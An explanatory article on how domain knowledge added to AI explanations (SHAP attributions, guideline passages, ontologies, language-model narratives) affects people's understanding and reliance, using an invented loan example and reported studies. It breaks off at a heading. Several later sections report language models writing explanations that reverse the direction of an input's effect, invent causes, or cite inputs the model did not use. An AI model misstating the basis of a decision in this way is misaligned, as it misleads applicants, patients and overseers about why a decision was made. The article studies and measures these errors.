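# How domain knowledge supplied with AI explanations affects understanding and reliance

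## What is domain knowledge, and how does it differ from an explanation of a model?

Explainable artificial intelligence studies how to show people why an AI system produced a particular output. Most of its methods yield a *model explanation*, an account of what led a particular model to a prediction. A person who has to act on the prediction often also needs *domain knowledge*, which consists of the facts, rules and causal relations of the decision's field, such as lending, medicine or engineering. Whether these are true does not depend on what any model computes. A *domain explanation* is a piece of domain knowledge that designers display beside a prediction or a model explanation.

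In an invented example, a bank uses a model to predict the risk that a loan applicant will default (fail to repay). The average predicted risk across all applicants is 0.20. For this applicant the model predicts 0.34, and the loan officer's screen shows three reasons: debt ratio +0.09, short credit history +0.07, income −0.02. The debt ratio is the share of pre-tax monthly income that goes on debt payments. This applicant earns $6,000 a month and pays $2,700 towards debts, a ratio of 45 percent, compared with an average of 30 percent.

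### How a feature attribution adds up

The list on the officer's screen is a *feature attribution*, a model explanation that gives each input (or "feature") a positive or negative contribution to the prediction. The contributions obey an additive rule:

prediction = average prediction + sum of contributions

0.34 = 0.20 + 0.09 + 0.07 − 0.02

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee made the rule a formal requirement, which they called local accuracy, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced the attribution method SHAP. SHAP calculates the contributions using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory. It adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order. It starts from the prediction one would expect while knowing nothing about the applicant, which is why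 the sum includes the average prediction.

An input's contribution is easy to calculate in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds the results. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give the contribution as the input's weight times its difference from the average. If the bank's model adds 0.006 to the risk for each percentage point of debt ratio, and the applicant's ratio is 15 points above average, the ratio contributes 15 × 0.006 = 0.09 to the risk.

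So the number depends on the comparison as well as on the applicant. Suppose the bank compared this applicant only with people whose loans it had approved, and that their average predicted risk is 0.12 and their average debt ratio is 25 percent. The applicant's debt ratio is now 20 points above average and contributes +0.12, and all the contributions must add up to 0.22 instead of 0.14, even though the model and the applicant haven't changed. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the reference point along with the numbers.

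US credit rules allow the same choice. A lender that refuses credit on the basis of a score has to disclose its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, lets the lender find them by comparing the applicant either with everyone who applied or only with those who scored at or just above the pass mark.

### A claim about the model and a claim about lending

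Suppose the officer's screen also shows this sentence: "A borrower who already spends much of each month's income on debts has little left for a new payment if work dries up." This is a domain explanation. It gives a reason why lenders commonly use the debt ratio as one measure of a borrower's ability to manage monthly payments, a practice described on the CFPB's consumer page *What is a debt-to-income ratio?* The sentence mentions neither the model nor this applicant, and its truth doesn't depend on whether the bank has a model.

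Anyone with access to the model can check "debt ratio +0.09" by running the calculation again, but checking the domain explanation requires looking at borrowers. The CFPB did this in 2020 when reconsidering a rule that gave a favoured legal status to mortgages with a debt ratio of at most 43 percent. Some commenters argued that the ratio reflects ability to repay better than the loan's price does, a question about borrowers that no feature attribution could have settled. The bureau found that price closely tracked how often borrowers fell behind early on, and worried that a fixed debt limit would shut out people who could repay. Its final rule, in the Federal Register (2020), replaced the limit with a threshold on price, though lenders must still consider either the debt ratio or the borrower's residual income.

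An explanation of a model can be true when the domain explanation offered for it is false, and vice versa. For example, a bank's model might add 0.05 to an applicant's predicted risk because the applicant drives an old car. The attribution is then correct even if the obvious domain explanation, that people with old cars are careless with money, is false. The CFPB commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example of a reason that a lender must disclose if the scoring system used it, even though its link to creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant. The lender need not describe how or why the factor counted, so US law requires the model's reason in this situation but leaves the domain explanation optional.

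Conversely, the attribution method itself can lead someone with sound domain knowledge to a false belief about the model. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on US health survey data to predict death within five years, using age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference as inputs, but not body mass index (BMI). They then computed Shapley values in two ways. The "interventional" method breaks the statistical links between the inputs already added and those still missing, and it gave BMI no credit. The "observational" method fills in the missing inputs with values that usually go together with the known ones. It gave BMI credit because knowing someone's BMI changes the best guess about their waist circumference, which the model does use. A doctor who read the observational values as a list of the model's inputs would wrongly conclude that it used BMI, even if her views on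 body weight and health were sound.

Chen and colleagues defended both the interventional and the observational calculations, for different purposes. The interventional calculation suits a refused loan applicant, who wants to know about the bank's particular model. Using records from the lending site LendingClub, the researchers set each applicant's highest-ranked inputs to the average, one after another, and the predicted odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. The observational calculation suits a biologist looking for genes behind a drug response, who cares little about any one model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined the response, the observational ranking recovered more of the 40.

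Patterns in data still fall short of domain knowledge because much of that knowledge is causal. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state these assumptions. The loan officer cannot conclude from +0.09 that paying off a credit card would make this applicant less likely to default. An explanation's *explanation scope* is the set of conclusions it can support, and here it includes only conclusions about the model's output.

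### Domain expertise, data analysis and AI expertise

A loan officer with twenty years of experience has *domain expertise*, a high level of knowledge of the field in which the decision is made. She knows how a debt ratio of 45 percent affects a household and when it is harmless, for instance because a car loan ends next month. She may not know that +0.09 is a distance from an average. A colleague with data-analysis skill would ask about that average and whether debt and income are correlated in the bank's records. *AI expertise* is knowledge of how models and explanation methods work and fail. Someone with it would ask which version of the Shapley calculation produced the list.

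Domain experts often get explanations that suit the other two groups. Sheth, Gaur and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-intensive Language Understanding for Explainable AI*, complained that "system oriented explanations" do little for these experts. In their example, a clinician wants to see a model's output compared with clinical guidelines, and gets little or no use from scores for single words in a patient's notes. They argued this from examples and did not test it on clinicians.

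Later work gives the complaint some support. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, separate domain, analysis and AI knowledge much as above, and note that SHAP values take expertise to understand. They also report that people with more domain knowledge depend less on explanations of single predictions, because they can often decide from the raw data. But the evidence on such people is thin, since only 12 of the 41 papers in the review tested a system on its intended domain experts. Most studies that recorded knowledge asked participants to rate their own, and these ratings may not match what participants know.

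### Understanding, trust and reliance

Claims about understanding have the same weakness. If the officer ticks "I understand why the model gave this score", she has reported *felt* understanding. *Measured* understanding requires a task with a right answer. To test her understanding of the model, a researcher can show her a new applicant and ask what the model will predict. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) recommended prediction tasks like this, along with interviews, in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* for studying how people picture an AI system. To test her understanding of the domain, the researcher has to ask about lending, and she could pass either test while failing the other.

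In an experiment on decision skills, *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) found no correlation between how much participants learned and how competent they felt. Participants who felt more closely related to the AI, as measured on a scale that included questions about trust, followed its wrong advice somewhat more often (a correlation of 0.22).

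*Trust* is a stated attitude, which researchers measure by questionnaire. *Reliance* is behaviour, meaning whether the officer does what the AI advised. She may distrust the model and follow it anyway because her manager expects it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies with objective measures of reliance and warn that trust scores do not show whether people rely on AI appropriately, by following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Some studies ask people how willing they would be to rely on a system in future tasks. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) calls this intended reliance and distinguishes it from accepting actual recommendations. Intended reliance is closer to trust because people report it themselves.

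### Counting over-reliance and under-reliance

Two rates describe how reliance goes wrong:

over-reliance rate = wrong advice followed / wrong advice given

under-reliance rate = right advice rejected / right advice given

*From Text to Trust* (2025) used these same fractions in a study of income and recidivism predictions. To illustrate them, suppose the officer decides yes or no on 30 applications. The AI advises her on each one, and its advice is right 21 times and wrong 9 times. She decides all 30 without domain explanations, then imagine she decides them again with the explanations and no memory of the first round.

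| | Without domain explanations | With domain explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 18 of 21 | 15 of 21 |
| Wrong advice followed | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
| Over-reliance rate | 67% | 33% |
| Under-reliance rate | 14% | 29% |
| Correct decisions | 21 of 30 (70%) | 21 of 30 (70%) |

With only two options, rejecting wrong advice always produces the right decision, so she makes 21 correct decisions in each round (18 + 3 in the first and 15 + 6 in the second). With the domain explanations, she avoided three errors but made three new ones. Her over-reliance halved while her accuracy stayed the same, so reporting either measure alone would be misleading. Whether the bank gains depends on which errors she makes, since approving a bad loan and refusing a good customer rarely cost the same. In neither round does she do better than the AI alone.

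Her overall rate of following advice fell from 80 to 60 percent. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes separating this rate from a person's ability to tell right advice from wrong, and the example shows why. She followed right advice more often than wrong advice in both rounds, and the gap grew from 19 percentage points in the first to 38 in the second. She had become better at telling them apart but also more reluctant to follow any advice. Because right advice was more than twice as common as wrong advice, her reluctance led her to reject enough right advice to cancel the gain.

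How often a person follows an AI's advice is, by itself, a poor measure of how accurate their decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if an AI is right two thirds of the time and a person follows it two thirds of the time, the person's accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent. In the officer's first round, with 24 of 30 pieces of advice followed, accuracy could be anywhere from 50 to 90 percent.

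Researchers also disagree about what should count as over-reliance. By one criterion in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, people over-rely when they accept advice more often than the system is right. The officer did this in her first round, when she accepted 80 percent of the advice and the system was right 70 percent of the time. By another criterion, people over-rely when they accept wrong advice more often than right advice, which she never did.

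The officer may also have reached the same answer as the AI before she saw its advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) holds that nobody can infer reliance from such cases, and *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's. If the officer had already reached the same wrong answer in four of the six cases where she followed wrong advice, five disagreements over wrong advice remain. She gave way in two of them, so her over-reliance rate drops from 67 to 40 percent. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view, so an experiment that collects first answers could understate over-reliance in a loan office where the score is on the screen from the start.

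## How is domain knowledge added to an explanation, and do people understand more?

The three reasons on the loan officer's screen are input names with numbers attached. They contain no domain knowledge, so developers have to add the sentence about borrowers who have little left each month separately. Some take such sentences from published guidelines, some write them by hand, and others have a language model write them. Developers have also used an *ontology*, a formal map of a field's concepts and how they relate, to reorganise the explanation itself.

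In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several explanations of an automated credit decision, including SHAP, and collected nine questionnaires and six interviews. The experts found the explanations hard to understand and said they lacked information. This doesn't establish that domain knowledge was the missing information. Studies that did add domain knowledge have mostly asked people whether they understood, without testing whether they did.

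### Passages from medical guidelines

*Informing Clinical Assessment by Contextualizing Post-Hoc Explanations of Risk Prediction Models* (Chari, Acharya and colleagues, 2023) describes a dashboard for doctors whose patients were recently diagnosed with type 2 diabetes. A neural network predicts the patient's risk of chronic kidney disease within a year from age group, sex and past diagnoses, and SHAP ranks these inputs by their contribution to the prediction. The dashboard shows this ranking beside passages from the American Diabetes Association's 2021 Standards of Care, a guideline that doctors already consult. Shruthi Chari later described the system in a chapter of her doctoral thesis, *An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (2024).

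Suppose SHAP ranks essential hypertension, the common form of high blood pressure, near the top for one patient. The program inserts the diagnosis into a template to form the question "What can be done for essential hypertension?" A language model then searches 2,379 sentences from the guideline and ranks those that might answer it. The researchers tried BERT and four related models, which are older language models used here to select existing passages rather than write new text. BERT sometimes returned a passage about the wrong kind of thing, such as a drug when the question concerned a disease. The researchers therefore ran the guideline through MetaMap, a tool that labels medical terms by type, such as disease or drug, and dropped candidates with unsuitable labels. They also used SNOMED CT, an ontology that places each disease under more general ones, to keep passages about a broader disease,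 assuming that advice about the broader disease also covers its subtypes.

Only the name of the diagnosis therefore links the attribution to the guideline. The question includes neither the sign nor the size of the contribution, so the passage on hypertension would be the same however much hypertension had moved the prediction. The passage also gives treatment advice, such as blood pressure targets, which doesn't tell a doctor why hypertension should predict kidney disease.

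To test the retrieval, one of the researchers marked the right answers in the guideline by hand, and a clinician checked some of them. On 71 questions about diagnoses, BERT's first answer was right 47 percent of the time. Adding the ontology and the labels didn't change that figure, but it moved right answers higher up the list, raising mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 for the whole ranking) from 0.39 to 0.44. On six questions about diabetes drugs, the first answer was right about 90 percent of the time, perhaps because the guideline mentions drugs by name. Newer language models have since replaced BERT in this kind of work, but the results show that a system can draw on an authoritative source and still pick the wrong passage.

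Four clinicians then tried the dashboard in separate sessions. Each saw three patients from a set of 20 typical high-risk cases, directed the demonstration and thought aloud. All four valued the links from kidney risk to the patient's other conditions and to the guideline. One reported having "learned something about celiac disease and abdominal pain connection" in people with diabetes. The clinicians also asked which risk factors the patient could change, whether any of the patient's current drugs harm the kidneys, and how a skull fracture raises the risk of kidney disease. The last question may have no medical answer, since a model trained on insurance claims can pick up associations that no guideline covers.

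The sessions are evidence of what clinicians want, but they had no comparison without the guideline passages and no questions with right answers. The clinician who learned something learned about medicine, and the sessions did not test whether any of the four had become better at predicting the model's output.

### Ontologies of explanations and of domains

The same thesis contains *MetaExplainer* (Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2025), which uses an ontology for a different purpose. Its "Explanation Ontology" records types of explanation, the questions each type suits and the methods that can produce it, but no facts about diabetes, the disease in the test data. A user might ask why a 60-year-old woman with a BMI of 28 is likely to have diabetes. A language model turns the question into a machine-readable form with age and BMI as filters, and classifies it as a request for a contrastive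 explanation, which compares the facts behind this outcome with those that would favour another. The program looks up the method for that type, SHAP, and runs it. Another language model writes the answer from SHAP's output, following a template for contrastive explanations.

Twenty university students and researchers who work with AI each rated 15 answers. In these ratings, more than 90 percent responded positively to questions about trust and curiosity, and 67 percent said the system met their overall needs. An automatic check of 170 generated answers scored them at 25 percent for faithfulness to the material they were supposed to summarise. The 70 percent faithfulness mentioned in the paper's abstract is for the SHAP values before a language model put them into words. The paper still describes the written explanations as accurate, but neither the automatic score, which can itself be wrong,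 nor the participants' satisfaction supports that description.

A domain ontology can simplify a *surrogate decision tree*, a small tree of yes-or-no tests that imitates a complicated model. *Concept Tree* (2019) explains that a developer first trains the complicated model on real outcomes, such as which borrowers defaulted, and then trains the tree on the model's predictions. *Fidelity* is the share of cases in which the two agree. If a tree and a bank's model agree on 920 of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 92 percent, and for the other 80 the tree explains a decision that the model did not make.

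TREPAN, a tree-building method from 1996, uses "m-of-n" tests, which an applicant passes by meeting at least m of n conditions. For example, a test might require at least two of these three: a late payment in the past year, an overdrawn account, an age under 25. Readers struggle with tests that mix different kinds of conditions. *Concept Tree* groups related variables under a concept, so that all the conditions in a single test would concern, say, payment difficulties. In Trepan Reloaded (2019), Confalonieri and colleagues used a domain ontology to help build the tree. *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a method of this kind, which maps each input to a concept in the ontology and uses the ontology to guide the search for a tree. According to *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020), the user study for Trepan Reloaded found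 that people understand an explanation better when its structure resembles how they already think about the data.

That finding is about how well people understand the decision tree. A tree that matches how a lender thinks is easier to follow, but if the bank's model combines overdrafts with age, the tree may have to leave that combination out. Readers would then understand the model less well even though they understood the tree better, and a comprehension test on the tree alone could not detect this. Researchers therefore have to report fidelity, which is how closely the tree's predictions match the model's, alongside comprehension.

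### Notes written by designers

Designers can write one note for each input, without using retrieval or ontologies, and have the program show it whenever that input is among the main contributors to the prediction. The sentence about borrowers with little left each month could be the note for the debt ratio. This approach lets a lending expert review every note before any applicant sees one. German Credit, a widely used public set of 1,000 loan applications from 1970s Germany, has 20 inputs, so the expert would have 20 notes to review.

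However, the notes are the same for every applicant. A note on why heavy debts make default more likely does not fit an applicant whose low debt ratio reduced the predicted risk. Writing separate notes for raised and lowered risk would double the number from 20 to 40, and would still not cover an input whose effect depends on another input, such as a debt ratio that matters less for people with large savings.

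Bove and colleagues worked on feature importance for non-experts in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* (2022). The paper's full title includes two aims, better understanding and greater satisfaction, which a study has to measure separately. *Directive Explanations for Monitoring the Risk of Diabetes Onset* (2023) cites this paper.

Participants also wanted notes of this kind in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which tested an explanation method on artificial data. Two groups solved the same assignments, one with written rules and the other with rules and charts, and their answers hardly differed. Participants said the explanations would be much easier to understand with meaningful names for the inputs and a real setting such as loan approval. This suggestion came from people who had struggled, and the study did not test it. Designers who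 want a more systematic basis for their notes can use work domain analysis, which maps the purposes and constraints of a workplace.

### Stories written by a language model

A language model can write a new text for every case, so the text can reflect whether each contribution raised or lowered the prediction. Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to write what they call SHAPstories. They prompted it with a description of the dataset and its inputs, an explanation of SHAP, the predicted outcome, and a table of the person's values and contributions. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences that uses the largest contributions and ends with a summary.

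GPT-4 receives no domain knowledge beyond descriptions of the inputs, so the rest comes from its training. In one story about a student who the model predicted would fail mathematics, GPT-4 wrote that poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". The table included the student's health score, but GPT-4 added the link between health and concentration.

In the first survey of SHAPstories, 66 people without data science training read stories about football matches or students and found them convincing 93 percent of the time. They saw a description of the inputs but no SHAP values, so they could not check whether the stories matched the attribution. Thirty-six data scientists, who did see the values, found the stories convincing 78 percent of the time. Only 39 percent of the data scientists felt more confident in their own understanding with a story, and 44 percent felt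 faster, but the figures rose to 92 and 89 percent when they imagined a lay audience. Five objected that the stories made assumptions that weren't necessarily correct, and one of them described this as "postulating beyond the facts".

Another survey did test understanding. Its 68 lay readers acted as bank employees and answered four kinds of question about credit assessments, once with a story and once with a SHAP plot.

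| Question | Correct with story | Correct with SHAP plot |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the best one-sentence summary of the reasons | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| Predict how changes in two inputs would affect the model's decision | 64.7% | 48.5% |
| Choose the statement that matches the explanation | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Make the credit decision (scored by agreement with the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences were statistically significant. The largest gain is easy to explain, because every story had to end with a summary and the question asked readers to pick one. The prediction question is a better test of whether people understood the model, and readers given stories scored 16 percentage points higher on it. That comparison is still imperfect, because each question concerned a different applicant and some applicants may have been easier to assess. Stories made no difference to the credit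 decision itself.

Readers also misjudged their speed. In this survey, 72 percent preferred the stories for speed, although answering took about 11 percent longer with a story than with a plot.

These results show that lay people read prose more successfully than SHAP plots, but not whether domain knowledge helped, because the stories both put the explanation into words and added context. To separate these effects, a study needs a third condition that gives the attribution in plain words with little or no added context.

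*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes software that lets a developer enter readable names and descriptions for the inputs, some background on the task, a language, and whether the reader is a layperson or an expert. The software sends all of this to OpenAI's GPT-4o with the SHAP values and the plot. It also sends a "guard prompt", which states that a prediction is not a diagnosis and defines the symbols on the plot, because in early trials ChatGPT had confused the average prediction with the prediction for the patient.

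The researchers trained a model to detect liver disease from blood tests and demographic data. They then showed people the SHAP plots alone, with a generic text that ChatGPT wrote when simply asked to explain the picture, and with the contextual text. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with statements such as "The explanation was clear and easy to comprehend".

| Average rating | SHAP plots only | With generic text | With contextual text |
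|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople (5) | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors (2) | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Both of the laypeople's gains are large for a five-point scale, but more of the improvement came from the generic text than from the context. Besides domain knowledge, the context added clearer names, the guard prompt and, for some participants, their native language. Five people are too few to separate these effects. Even with everything included, the laypeople's average was only a little above the middle of the scale.

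The two doctors' average rating rose by 0.3 with the context, a total of three points across ten ratings (five statements each). They said they could interpret the SHAP output directly and preferred a short text to an elaborate one. This fits Ziadeh and Knoche's finding that people with more domain knowledge depend less on explanations of single predictions, but two doctors are too few to support a general conclusion. No one tested whether the doctors understood the model as well as they thought.

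None of these user studies measured how much domain knowledge adds to people's understanding of a model when the attribution is already in plain words. ContextualSHAP had the conditions closest to this comparison but collected only ratings. SHAPstories tested people on questions with right answers but had no condition that gave the attribution in plain words alone.

### Where an invented reason comes from

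An attribution such as "short credit history +0.07" gives the size of an effect on the prediction, but not why the history is short or why that should matter. Someone who prompts a language model for a story with causes and effects is therefore requesting material that the attribution lacks. The model writes text that is likely given the prompt and its training data, which includes many accounts of why banks turn people down. Ordinary text generation has no step that checks each clause against the table of contributions, so the story can include a reason that is common among refused applicants but doesn't apply to this one.

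Suppose the bank refuses the applicant from the earlier example and asks a language model to explain the three contributions to her. Every part of the model's explanation sounds like something a bank would write: "Your debt payments take up 45 percent of your income, well above the average. Your credit history is short, probably because you moved to this country recently, and your income is too low to support another loan."

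| Claim in the story | Applicant's data | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Debts take up 45 percent of her income and count against her | Correct | Correct: debt ratio +0.09 |
| Her income is too low and counts against her | $6,000 a month | Wrong: income −0.02, which lowered her predicted risk |
| Her credit history is short because she moved recently | No record of a move | No cause for the short history |

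The claim about her income contradicts the attribution, and neither the data nor the attribution supports the claim that she moved to a new country. The claim about the move might do more harm if it happened to be true, because an applicant who really had moved could conclude that the bank held it against her, while one who had never moved would at least know that something was wrong.

Published examples contain both kinds of error. In the loan story that Martens and colleagues printed, GPT-4 wrote that the applicant lived "in their own house", although the table recorded that he rented. Dwiyanti and colleagues' contextual version was supposed to be the more careful one, but its sample text on a patient with a high level of the enzyme GGT mentions liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The domain knowledge is correct, since alcohol can raise GGT. However, the dataset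 held only laboratory results and demographic data, so it could not show whether this patient drank.

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, counted how often such texts misreport the attribution. They took 100 people with an unfavourable prediction from each of four datasets, on credit, employment, school performance and law school, and had five language models explain each case. The prompt included the three largest contributions and their signs, so the models had the correct answers. Another language model extracted the value, direction and rank that each text gave for each input, and a program compared these with the originals. The researchers checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

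| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct | Directions correct, German Credit only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% | 92.7% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% | 60.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% | 67.8% |

The two most expensive models made the fewest errors, and the two small ones got the direction of an input's effect, whether it helped or hurt the person, wrong for about a quarter of the inputs. In 86 percent of direction errors, the text presented an input that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call these "plausible falsehoods". The small models described more than half of all helpful inputs this way, compared with 3 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

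Some of these errors follow general knowledge about the domain. In the German Credit model, having no checking account lowered the predicted risk, and so did a credit history labelled "critical". Most people would guess the opposite, and GPT-4o mini never described these cases correctly. In the employment data, one to five years of experience counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, saying that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment". The model had learned something else, though the rule may well hold for employees in general. An explanation that presents the general rule as the model's reason hides the conflict between the rule and the model, which a domain expert would want to investigate.

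Other errors arose because nothing in the prompt seemed to justify the decision. For a third of the students, the three largest contributions all pointed towards passing. They still received an unfavourable decision because the researchers had set the cut-off at a 10 percent risk of failing, so even a student with a 12 percent risk would get one. An honest explanation would have mentioned the low cut-off. Two Mistral models instead described strengths as weaknesses, in one case telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

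Health is the clearest example of how the same domain knowledge can be right in one explanation and wrong in another. The student model that Martens and colleagues explained in 2023 used health as an input, so a sentence about poor health and concentration could at least refer to something the model used. In the 2026 experiment, the researchers had removed health from the model's inputs and said so in the prompt. Nearly half of GPT-4o mini's remarks about health still claimed that it affected the outcome. In one, GPT-4o mini wrote to a student that very bad health "can significantly affect your ability to focus and perform well in school". That is false as an account of the prediction because the model did not use health, though teachers might agree with the sentence itself.

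### Checking the text against its source

The comparison that Van den Bulck and colleagues used for measurement can also help correct a text before anyone reads it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) uses one component to extract the rank, sign and value of each input from a draft and compare them with the SHAP table. Another component turns any mismatches into correction instructions that include the right figures. This procedure should catch the claim about income in the invented loan story, because the story gives income the wrong sign.

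This check would not catch the claim about moving to a new country, because that claim has no rank, sign or value to compare. A narrative can score 100 percent on all three measures and still contain any number of invented causes. The accuracy figures above have the same limitation, so we can learn little from the strongest models' scores about how often those models add unsupported reasons. To find such reasons, someone would have to list every claim in the text that goes beyond the inputs, then check claims about the person against that person's records and claims about the field against lending or medical sources.

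A language model given a trusted source to write from should invent less. *NEURON* (2026) applies this to clinical predictions by grounding its narratives in retrieved text, much as the diabetes dashboard drew on guidelines. Over 30 repeated runs, the narratives covered about 94 percent of the weight that SHAP assigned to the prediction model's inputs. They scored 0.79 for sensemaking, compared with 0.27 for the SHAP output alone. Even when a narrative mentions the inputs that mattered, the retrieved medical text may not explain why they mattered to the prediction model. The sensemaking score is also a rating of the explanation, not a test of what a clinician can do with it.

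An explanation can also read well without helping its reader do the task. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explain forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, using a method that had scored highly for coherence and plausibility. The same two language models then served as the readers. In the first experiment, they judged how far off each forecast was. They were right 41.7 percent of the time when given the inputs, the SHAP values and the forecasting model's error statistics, and 39.2 percent when also given an explanation, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of the five tasks. They did raise the readers' reported confidence, and a comparison with uninformative text showed that this came from having text to read, whatever it said. When the inputs were unlike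 anything in the training data, readers with an explanation were worse at noticing that the forecast was unreliable.

These readers could already use a table of SHAP values, whereas many of Martens and colleagues' lay readers could not use a plot. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who need the numbers put into words, but better evidence that the words added no useful information beyond the numbers. The tasks also differed. Readers could answer most of the SHAPstories questions from the story, whereas judging how far off a forecast is requires deciding when the model is likely to be wrong.

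## Does added domain knowledge change when people rely on the AI?

The most direct evidence comes from Murat Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), and from an article he wrote with Catherine Burns, *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI* (2022). Both report that people without financial expertise relied less on an AI assistant's wrong advice when they had access to domain knowledge. The thesis and article differ on whether those people also made better investments.

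### Turning a map of lending into a display

Dikmen used *work domain analysis* to decide what knowledge to add. The method grew out of the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's research on how operators run complex plants. An analyst maps a field from its purposes at the top down to the physical means that serve them. In finance, the bottom level is mostly money and records. The map describes the field rather than any particular AI model, so it is a natural source of domain explanations.

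For the invented bank from the earlier sections, a map could look like this:

| Level | Content for a bank that lends to households |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Lend money that borrowers repay, at a profit |
| Values and priorities | Interest earned, weighed against losses from default |
| General functions | Judge whether the applicant can repay; set the amount and price |
| Processes | Compare income with debts and living costs; review past payments |
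| Means | Income, savings, payslips, credit reports |

Reading upwards from any entry shows why it matters, and reading downwards shows how people carry it out. The debt ratio belongs among the processes. One level up, it matters because it bears on whether the applicant can repay. One level down, a credit report lists her separate debts. The attribution "debt ratio +0.09" has none of these links, but a designer could use them to add a short calculation to the loan officer's screen:

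$6,000 income − $1,200 tax − $2,700 debt payments − $1,700 living costs = $400 left each month

If the new loan costs $350 a month, the applicant will have $50 left. The officer can now see what a debt ratio of 45 percent means for this household, and she can check each figure against a document.

In Dikmen and Burns's article, expert decision makers identified the knowledge that non-experts then received.

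### The credit and investing studies

Dikmen first ran an online study in which 100 people gave their views of an AI used for credit approval. Work domain analysis had suggested where the existing explanations lacked domain knowledge. Adding that knowledge improved some of the participants' perceptions, and contextual factors also affected these perceptions. The study measured attitudes, so it could not show whether people would follow the AI's advice at the right times.

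In Dikmen's next study, 60 people made investing decisions with an AI assistant. Some saw domain knowledge on a separate display, some saw it inside the assistant, and the rest saw none. Those who saw the domain knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong. According to the thesis abstract, they also performed the task better, and the knowledge had only a limited effect on how they perceived the AI.

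In Dikmen and Burns's article, non-experts again invested with an AI assistant, using a simulator of peer-to-peer lending, in which individuals lend to other individuals through a website. Some were given domain knowledge and others were not. As in the thesis, those with the knowledge relied less on wrong advice. According to the abstract, they also reported less trust in the assistant, and their overall investing performance did not differ from that of the others.

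The two descriptions are similar and may concern the same experiment, but the article's abstract does not give the number of participants or mention the two kinds of display. Even if the experiment was the same, the thesis and the article could measure performance differently, for example by the number of sound decisions in one and total returns in the other. The abstracts therefore leave the effect on performance unresolved. They also do not state how much reliance on wrong advice fell.

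Over-reliance can fall without much effect on returns. Suppose an investor considers 20 loans and the assistant is wrong about four of them. If domain knowledge cuts her over-reliance rate from 75 to 50 percent, she follows wrong advice twice instead of three times. Ordinary variation in the returns on the other loans could easily hide the benefit of avoiding one mistake in 20 decisions. She may also turn down a bad loan the assistant recommended and put the money into another bad one.

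The thesis experiment also had only 60 participants, or 20 per condition if they were split evenly. A comparison between two groups of 20 has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large. The study could therefore miss a useful gain in performance, and it could easily miss a difference between the two displays. That difference would matter to designers because an investor can read a separate display before looking at the advice, whereas knowledge inside the assistant may come across as an argument for whatever the assistant recommends.

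Lower trust could mean that the investors had learned to recognise weak advice, or only that they had become wary of all of the assistant's advice. The under-reliance rate (how often they rejected correct advice) would help distinguish the two, but neither abstract gives results for cases where the assistant was right.

Dikmen also interviewed the participants in the 60-person study about how they pictured the AI and used it. He found that they used it in several different ways when making decisions. For instance, one investor might choose a loan first and then look for confirmation, while another might start from the recommendation and look for a reason to reject it. The same display could help the second investor and make no difference to the first, and a group average would hide this.

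He then combined the interviews with the measurements in two analyses. One used decision ladders, which are diagrams of the steps from noticing that a decision is needed to acting on it, including the shortcuts people take. An AI recommendation offers a shortcut because the user can go straight from reading it to accepting it. The other analysis compared the strategies people use for the same task. Dikmen concluded that designing for non-experts is complicated. A single added display is therefore unlikely to suit all of them.

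### A check that does not come from the model

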